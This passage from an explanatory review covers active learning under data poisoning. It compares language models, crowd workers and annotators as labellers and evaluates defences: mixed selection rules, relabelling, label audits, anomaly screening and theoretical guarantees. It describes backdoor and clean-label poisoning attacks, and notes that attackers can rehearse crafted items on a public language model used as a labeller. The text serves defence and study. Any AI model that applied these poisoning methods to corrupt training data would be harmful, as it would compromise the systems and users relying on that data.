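| Sentences from medical abstracts | 73.1% | 68.0% | 77.7% |

A plain majority vote did worse than the best single model on every task, presumably because weaker models outvoted better ones or several made the same mistake. The best model for news and medical text was not the best for the other two tasks, so a developer needs some correct labels to find out which model to trust. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones of the same size would probably make fewer errors.

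Even the learned combination got about one in five labels wrong on two tasks, yet classifiers trained on its labels performed nearly as well as those trained on the correct ones. This is partly because the system gives a label half weight when it differs from the prediction of the classifier being trained. The system also trains the classifier to avoid answers to which all five models give a very low probability. When the label is right and the classifier is wrong, however, halving the weight discounts a label the classifier needs.

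The system that Qi and colleagues call human-free starts from 50 true labels and is tuned on a separate labelled set, which contained 29,672 items for the medical task. The tasks are also well-known public benchmarks, which may have been in the language models' training data. Hakimi and colleagues collected new comments partly to reduce this risk.

In *LAUD*, Chou and Chou (2025) tested a language model as the labeller on a company's own data. They trained a classifier to find coffee and tea among 100,000 product names, using 160 labels from either one person or Google's Gemini. For coffee, 98% of the products the classifier picked out were correct with human labels and 95% with Gemini's. For tea, the figures were 95% and 93%.

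The number of products selected differed more than those figures did. With Gemini's labels, the classifier selected 2,535 coffee products, compared with 4,249 with the person's labels. For tea, it selected 8,434, compared with 4,320. If the accuracy estimates are right, the classifier missed at least 1,700 coffee products with Gemini's labels that it found with the person's, and at least 3,700 teas with the person's labels that it found with Gemini's. Chou and Chou could not explain the difference. A developer who checked only whether the selected products were correct would not have noticed it.

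### Whether practitioners still need active learning

Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Of the 138 who had ever been short of labelled data, 94% agreed that this shortage was still a limiting factor, and only 30% thought that training data written by generative AI was a workable solution for their own tasks. In 33 recent projects that combined active learning with human annotators, uncertainty sampling was the most common way to select items. The people behind 28 of them said they would use active learning again.

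The survey closed in January 2025, before GPT-5.2 existed, so it cannot show whether people would give the same answers now that they can have 26,000 comments labelled for $28. The researchers also invited 601 people who had published on active learning, which probably made the sample more favourable to it. Asked about future trends, respondents most often mentioned language models as annotators, although only eight did so. Romberg and colleagues are cautious about the idea and cite a 2025 study in which labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in more than a third of cases.

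Their respondents' reasons for avoiding active learning may matter more now. Among those who had not used it, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 37% expected setup to take too much work. Romberg and colleagues add that nobody can reliably estimate the savings in advance. Having a language model label the whole pool avoids these problems, as long as the model is good at the task.

The case for active learning is therefore strongest where no cheap program gives good labels, as with new malware or medical images that only specialists can read. People still have to label a test set, because a language model that checks its own labels will repeat its mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues needed 1,200 human-labelled comments to find that GPT-5.2's labels were good enough.

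### Errors that an attacker can rehearse

People's mistakes vary, because one annotator is tired and another misreads a word. A language model given the same text and settings will usually repeat its mistake, and so will every other developer's copy of that model. If the developer uses a public model, an attacker can therefore test items on it privately and submit only those that get the wanted label, much as Yang and colleagues did with antivirus engines. An attacker cannot test thousands of items on a team of crowd workers without somebody noticing. Text can also influence the language model that labels it.

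A clean-label attack relies on correct labels, so more accurate labelling would not stop it. A program that returns only labels also cannot report that an item looks odd.

### When crowd workers use language models

A developer who pays for human labels may get a language model's labels anyway. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) later put the figure at about 30% for the same kind of task. Asking workers not to use the models and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

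More recent figures differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in all and found signs of language model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

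All these studies asked people to write something, the kind of task where a language model saves the most effort. Choosing "dog" or "cat" takes less time than asking a chatbot, so workers probably use one less often for simple image labels, unless they automate the whole job. The risk is higher when they have to label long or difficult texts. None of the studies measured how often workers use a language model when they only have to choose a label.

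When workers do use language models to label, paying several people for the same label loses much of its value. Veselovsky and colleagues found that answers written with language models were good but very similar to one another. If three workers all consult the same model, their majority vote is that model's answer. At the rates in the TikTok study, the developer would pay about 25 cents for a label that GPT-5.2 could supply for a tenth of a cent, and would believe that three people had checked it.

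Screening out poor work is expensive too. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of what the word "they" refers to, researchers discarded the answers of 23 of 41 crowd workers, mostly because of inattention and poor quality. The researchers still had to pay everyone, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33 instead of $40.98. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate than the crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

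## Defences in selection, labelling and retraining

A developer can try to stop a crafted item when the system selects it, when an annotator labels it or when the model trains on it, but every defence uses up labels or loses some of the accuracy gained from active learning.

### Mixing selection rules

In 2017, David Miller and colleagues ran the most direct test of a defence at selection. Their attacker knows the labelled items, the pool and the current decision boundary. In each round, the attacker moves every available item straight onto the boundary, creating candidates for which the model's uncertainty is highest. The attacker then adds the candidate with the lowest expected utility to the pool.

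Expected utility estimates how good the model would be after learning from an item. The system assumes a label for the item, retrains the model, and averages across all the data the probability that the retrained model assigns to the right answer. Where the right answer is unknown, it weights the possible answers by the current model's probabilities. It then repeats this for the item's other possible label and averages the two results, weighting each by the current model's probability for that label.

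A learner can also select the item with the highest expected utility. The researchers compared this rule with uncertainty sampling, random selection and mixtures. A mixture uses expected utility (or random selection) with probability p and uncertainty sampling otherwise, so with p = 0.75, about a quarter of selections use uncertainty sampling.

The first test reused the two-dimensional problem from Brad Miller's 2014 demonstration. Two round clusters of points overlap slightly, and the best boundary is the vertical line halfway between their centres. The model, which draws a straight boundary, started with five labelled points from each class and a pool of 190 unlabelled points. Each point was labelled by which side of the best line it fell on, so the oracle made no mistakes.

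Under pure uncertainty sampling, the system selected the attacker's point in every round, and after nine labels the boundary was visibly tilted. Over ten runs, the attack slowed learning, lowering accuracy for about the first 15 labels, but did no lasting damage. By then the boundary was nearly right, and a correctly labelled point on it may help locate it.

The attack hardly affected selection by expected utility alone, but this method took most of its items from one class and learned a worse decision boundary. Random selection also withstood the attack but ended up less accurate than the mixtures.

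In the second, harder test, the model had to tell handwritten 5s from 6s using 784 pixel values, and the attack delayed learning much more than in the two-dimensional test.

| Selection rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Best | Worst |
| Expected utility | Fast start, then a poor boundary | Fast start, then a poor boundary |
| Random | Poor | Good |
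| Mixtures | All similar to one another | Good, and best with p = 0.75 |

The mixtures worked well both with and without an attacker, so a mixture is a good choice for a developer who doesn't know whether one is present. The researchers kept some uncertainty sampling in every mixture because it is good at finding classes nobody has labelled yet, such as a new type of network attack.

The digit oracle was a second classifier, trained on the whole dataset. It had to label every image, even a crafted one that looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. A person might reject some of these blends, which resemble the ones Baum and Lang's volunteers could not label. A rejected image wastes a query but does not move the boundary, so the test may overstate the damage with human annotators.

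It also favours the defence, because the attacker picked the items with the lowest expected utility and the defence looked for those with the highest. An attacker who knew about the mixture might craft different items. Expected utility also takes a lot of computation. With 190 items and two possible labels, the system has to retrain the model 380 times to make one selection, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large neural network with a pool of 40,000 items.

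Selecting some items at random avoids that computation. In the earlier example of 40,000 clean items and 500 crafted ones, a system that always ranked the crafted ones first used all 500 of its labels on them. If three quarters of its selections were random, about 130 labels would go to crafted items, 125 through uncertainty sampling and five by chance. Even when there is no attack, this protection uses 375 of the 500 labels on items picked without regard to their value.

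### Other selection rules against later attacks

Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining acquisition functions so that an attacker has no fixed rule to optimise against. They did not test this, and nobody seems to have tested a mixture against the later attacks, but their results suggest that it would help. The share of crafted items selected correlated with attack success at 0.70, so a rule that selects fewer of them should usually weaken the backdoor. It would not always be enough, since their stripe trigger worked on SVHN even under random selection.

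Switching to a selection rule that the attacker did not expect can also help. Zhi and colleagues tuned images of clothing to have high entropy and gave them the faint patch trigger. Entropy sampling selected 62.2% of them, but margin sampling selected only 13.4%, not much more than the 9.6% under random selection. The protection would probably shrink if the attacker learned of the switch and tuned the images for margin sampling instead.

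Uncertainty sampling can work against a backdoor if the attacker has not tuned the items for selection. Before tuning, entropy sampling selected 2.0% of those crafted clothing images, compared with 12.8% under random selection. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), 5% of the items in a labelled dataset were poisoned, but subsets chosen by entropy, margin or least confidence contained a smaller share, probably because the model learns a trigger quickly and then becomes confident about the images that carry it.

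The backdoor remained even with fewer poisoned items. Of the standard methods compared, only EL2N seemed robust, with an attack success rate of 2% to 6%. EL2N measures how far a prediction is from the item's label, so an active learner cannot use it on unlabelled items.

Selecting for diversity should defeat Müller and Böttinger's attack, because all their crafted items have nearly the same features. But CoreSet selects items far from anything already labelled, and an attacker could supply those without knowing the model's decision boundary. Each item would have to be unusual in a different way, because once one was labelled, the system would pass over similar ones. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) reports better accuracy than CoreSet from combining uncertainty and diversity, so a mixed rule need not reduce accuracy. It mentions poisoning as a risk, but its experiments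 measure accuracy.

### Letting annotators reject an item

Many labelling forms make the annotator choose from a fixed list of classes. Miller and colleagues point out that a system can also have an "unknown" class, and that annotators can reject items they cannot confidently label. They give the example of a dictionary attack on a spam filter, in which a spammer uses an address already known for spam to send messages full of words common in ordinary email. The label "spam" is correct, but training on these messages makes the filter treat ordinary words as a sign of spam. In a 2011 study they review, the filter blocked a great deal of legitimate email once such messages made up 5% of its training data.

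These messages look unusual even for spam. If the annotator or the system marked them "unknown", the filter would not use them to learn what spam looks like. Miller and colleagues also suggest letting the filter model several kinds of spam separately and add a new kind when messages don't fit the existing ones. The attack would then affect only its own category, which the filter could drop once the messages stopped. They did not test either idea.

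Letting annotators reject items loses some useful labels, because legitimate items can also be hard to label and uncertainty sampling selects many of these. If annotators reject one item in five and are still paid for it, each usable label costs 25% more.

Letting annotators answer "unsure" does little against an item that looks ordinary. Workers in the SageMaker test of Double-Cross had this option, but they hardly ever used it for images with a trigger.

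### Annotators who lie

When an annotator gives false labels on purpose, asking several people and taking a majority vote works only while the honest ones are in the majority. A developer who knows how reliable each person is can do better. Suppose that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others, who usually lie, are right only 20% of the time. The first labels a picture "aeroplane" and the other two label it "frog". The majority says "frog". But if the two classes are equally common and the annotators act independently, the odds in favour of "aeroplane" are:

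(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.80 / 0.20) = 304 to 1

When there are only two classes, an annotator who habitually lies is quite informative, as long as the developer has recognised the habit and can reverse the labels. *Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019) models the annotators and the data together to work out whom to trust. The method beat majority voting when weak and malicious annotators outnumbered genuine ones. With a third of the annotators genuine, it did as well as a learner that always received correct labels.

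An annotator who lies selectively is harder to catch, because someone who labels 98% of items correctly and lies only about one company's adverts will still have an excellent overall score. The developer also needs some trusted labels or a reliable pattern in the data, because liars who always agree with each other can look just like honest annotators.

Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, combine scoring with relabelling. Their system works as follows:

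1. It sorts the pool into clusters and selects the items in each that are farthest from anything already labelled.
2. After annotators label the batch, the system adds slightly altered copies of the labelled images, which need no new labels, and retrains the model.
3. It tests the new model on a secret set of trusted items. If accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen threshold, three other people relabel the batch.
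4. If the three disagree about an item, the system discards it. If they agree with one another but not with the original annotator, it lowers that annotator's trust score.

The test used 3,000 pictures of aeroplanes and frogs and eleven simulated annotators. Ordinary annotators made mistakes 5% of the time, and in the attack one of the eleven deliberately labelled aeroplanes as frogs. The target was 89% accuracy, which the model reached when trained on the whole set with only the ordinary mistakes.

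With no malicious annotator, random selection needed 1,186 labels on average to reach the target and the new method needed 572. With one malicious annotator, random selection never reached the target. Its accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, and was about 50% after all 3,000 labels. The new method reached 89% accuracy, but needed about 1,000 labels, about three quarters more than without the malicious annotator.

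Random selection produced a classifier no better than guessing. If the eleven annotators shared the work equally, the malicious one would have mislabelled only about 9% of the aeroplanes, which seems too few to cause this result, and the paper does not explain it. The new method differs from random selection in how it selects items, adds copies and checks labels, so the experiment does not show how much the checks contributed.

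Relabelling is expensive too. At an error rate of 5%, three honest people would disagree on about 14% of items, and the system would discard those items after paying for four labels on each.

Lin and colleagues also tested their method against the feature-collision attack from *Poison Frogs!*. The method reached an overall accuracy similar to that of random selection with about half as many labels. But the attack targets a single image, so overall accuracy does not show whether the defence stopped it.

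### Testing new data before keeping it

Holding back each batch until the retrained model has passed a test is a sensible precaution against attacks that lower accuracy. The developer needs a trusted set that the attacker cannot see or influence, and must pay separately for its labels. The test also needs the right earlier model as its baseline. Lin and colleagues compare each model with the one immediately before it, so an attacker could stay just under the threshold every time. With a threshold of one percentage point, ten batches that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points would all pass, for a total loss of 9 points.

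A backdoored model can easily pass a test of accuracy on ordinary images. Zhi and colleagues trained one model on a pool with crafted items and another on the same pool without them, and found no significant difference in accuracy on ordinary images. In some cases, accuracy on the original kind of data rose slightly. To detect the backdoor, the developer would have to test the model on images that carry the trigger, but usually does not know what the trigger looks like.

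### Checking labels against similar items

A developer with no trusted labels can still check whether each label fits its item. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested such audits against FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. After FLIP changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, a model trained on the resulting dataset classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the trigger was present.

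The neighbour audit finds the 20 images most similar to each image and counts how many have a different label. The prototype audit averages the features of each class and flags images that match another class's average better than their own. The results of both depend on which network extracts the features. Dey and Islam tested the neighbour audit on an attack that made the model call dogs "cats". With features from the model trained on the changed labels, the audit ranked a changed label as more suspicious than a correct one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. That figure rose to 97% with features from DINOv2, a public network that was not trained on those labels.

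The first model had learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats, so its features no longer showed that the labels were wrong. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of model on correct labels, and the figure rose to 99.5%.

The table compares the prototype audit, run on DINOv2 features, with SPECTRE, an earlier defence that searches the features of the model trained on the poisoned data. In every case, the researchers deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model from scratch.

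| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

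False labels are harder to detect between dogs and cats than between trucks and deer because some dogs look enough like cats for the wrong label to seem plausible. The researchers found 265 dog images that an attacker could relabel as cats without contradicting the labels of most neighbouring images, but no truck images that could be relabelled as deer in this way.

Deleting correctly labelled images would do more harm in active learning, where the developer has paid for each label. To catch 90% of the changed truck labels, the prototype audit deleted 69 correctly labelled images and SPECTRE deleted 8,555. At the 8.3 cents per label paid to crowd workers in the TikTok study, the lost labels would cost about $6 for the prototype audit and $710 for SPECTRE.

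Detection scores were a poor guide to safety. On images of dogs and cats, an established method called Confident Learning ranked changed labels slightly better overall than the prototype audit did. But when each method deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit. A developer can delete only the items at the top of the ranking, where Confident Learning put fewer of the changed labels.

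An attacker who knows about the audit can avoid it. When the attacker chose labels that would look normal under the prototype audit, that audit caught only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour audit caught 58.5% of the same labels. But when models were retrained after each audit had deleted 5% of the data, the attack success rates were 24.2% with the prototype audit and 22.2% with the neighbour audit, too close to separate with three runs. Both rates were only four or five points lower than with no deletion. Choosing labels to avoid the audit had already made the attack much weaker, although an attacker who redesigned the attack from the start might lose less of its strength.

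Label audits cannot catch a clean-label attack, because a Rottweiler labelled "Rottweiler" agrees with its neighbours. An audit that relies on a public network could also create a new weakness if the attacker can alter images. Müller and Böttinger's attack moves an image's features in a known public network, so an audit using the same network would compare the image with the wrong neighbours.

### Screening out unusual items

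If the label is correct, the developer has to look for something odd about the item itself. Miller and colleagues think fairly simple anomaly detection could defeat the 2014 attack, because the attacker has to place many items near the decision boundary. The bright specks that Papernot and colleagues added to digits would also stand out from the surrounding pixels. Lu and colleagues' check for abnormal pixel values, described earlier, recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Müller and Böttinger's items have features close to zero, which ordinary photographs almost never have, so checking feature sizes would probably find them.

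Active learning looks for unusual items, but an anomaly screen removes them. If a screen discards the strangest 1% of a pool of 40,000 items, those 400 may include most of the 500 that the system would have chosen to label. In malware detection, they may also include the first examples of a new threat. Miller and colleagues recommend both anomaly detection and uncertainty sampling, the latter because it finds unknown classes, but they do not say how a screen should distinguish a new class from an attack.

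One alternative to deleting strange items is to investigate them, as the analysts who work with AI² do. Investigating an item takes far more effort than labelling a photograph, and the system remains vulnerable to the flood of harmless oddities described earlier.

Another defence is to label a few items from each group of similar items and check whether the labels agree. In a feature collision, items with almost identical features have many different labels. If a group contains ten classes in equal numbers, five labels drawn from it will all match only about once in 10,000 times, so the system could stop labelling the group when the first five disagree and save the rest of its budget. Items from a new malware family would usually get the same label, and the system would go on learning from them. The check would miss a clean-label backdoor, because a group of ships that all carry the same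 hidden stripes would also get matching labels. Nobody appears to have tested this defence on an active learner.

### What theory can guarantee

Some defences have proofs that hold for every attack that satisfies their assumptions. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) let the attacker replace a fraction η of the pool with any items and labels. They assume the developer knows an upper limit on η and that some rule of the chosen type, such as a straight line, labels every clean item correctly.

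The learner goes through the pool in order and keeps every rule that has made no more than ηm mistakes so far, where m is the size of the pool. It asks for a label only when the remaining rules disagree about an item. After training, it answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise abstains. The true rule can never make more than ηm mistakes, so it always remains, and any unanimous answer must be correct.

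In the threshold example, suppose the attacker has corrupted 10 of the 1,000 evenly spaced points in the pool, so η is 1%. The method keeps only thresholds within about 2η of the true one. If the true threshold is 0.637, the method abstains only between about 0.617 and 0.657 and is guaranteed to be right on the other 96% of the line.

Achieving the guarantee takes extra labels. The attacker may arrange for the learner's first ηm queries to fall on corrupted items, so the learner may not reach a clean item until after those queries. Müller and Böttinger's attack used 500 crafted items and a budget of 500 labels, so the learner could use its whole budget before reaching a clean item, however large the pool was.

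Balcan and colleagues also analyse an attacker who cannot predict the learner's random choices. For data spread evenly through a ball and divided by a flat boundary, they compare the number of labels needed with that of ordinary learning. When the developer wants an extra error far smaller than η, active learning reduces the number by a factor of roughly:

1 / (√d × η)

Here d is the number of features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the saving with 100 features is about tenfold at 1% corruption and disappears at 10%.

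The assumption that one rule of the chosen type is always right is strong. A large neural network makes it easier to satisfy because it can represent almost any rule. But many different networks would then fit the labels and disagree about new items, so the learner would abstain most of the time. Balcan and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for cases with no perfect rule. In those cases, the learner can give a wrong answer only where every rule with low error on the clean data would also be wrong.

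In *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, a 2026 paper for the learning theory conference COLT, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study an attacker who adds fake accounts to a social network. The attacker can create as many fake accounts as there are real ones and link them to one another in any way, but can connect them to at most b real accounts. The learner sees the network and can ask an oracle whether a given account is fake.

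When fakes make up a sizeable share of the network, the learner needs roughly b/ε questions to find them with an error of ε times their number, where b is the number of real accounts the attacker has reached, again leaving out constants and logarithms. If the attacker has reached 200 real accounts and the developer accepts an error of 10%, the learner needs about 2,000 questions. The number of questions depends mainly on how many real accounts the attacker has reached. Fake accounts are easy to create, but persuading real people to connect with them takes effort.

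The theorem also requires the real network to be well connected. If it contains a large community with few links to the rest, a block of fake accounts can look just like that community. The number of real accounts the attacker reaches must be far smaller than the number of outside neighbours of any large group in the network. How much smaller depends on the sixth power of the allowed error, measured as a share of all accounts. For an error of 10%, the sixth power is one in a million, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of questions grows than for planning a real investigation.

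This defence covers fake links but not altered photographs, and it assumes that the oracle always tells the truth. The oracle must also say whether an attacker planted the item. Annotators in ordinary labelling projects do not have to judge this, and they often cannot tell from the item alone.
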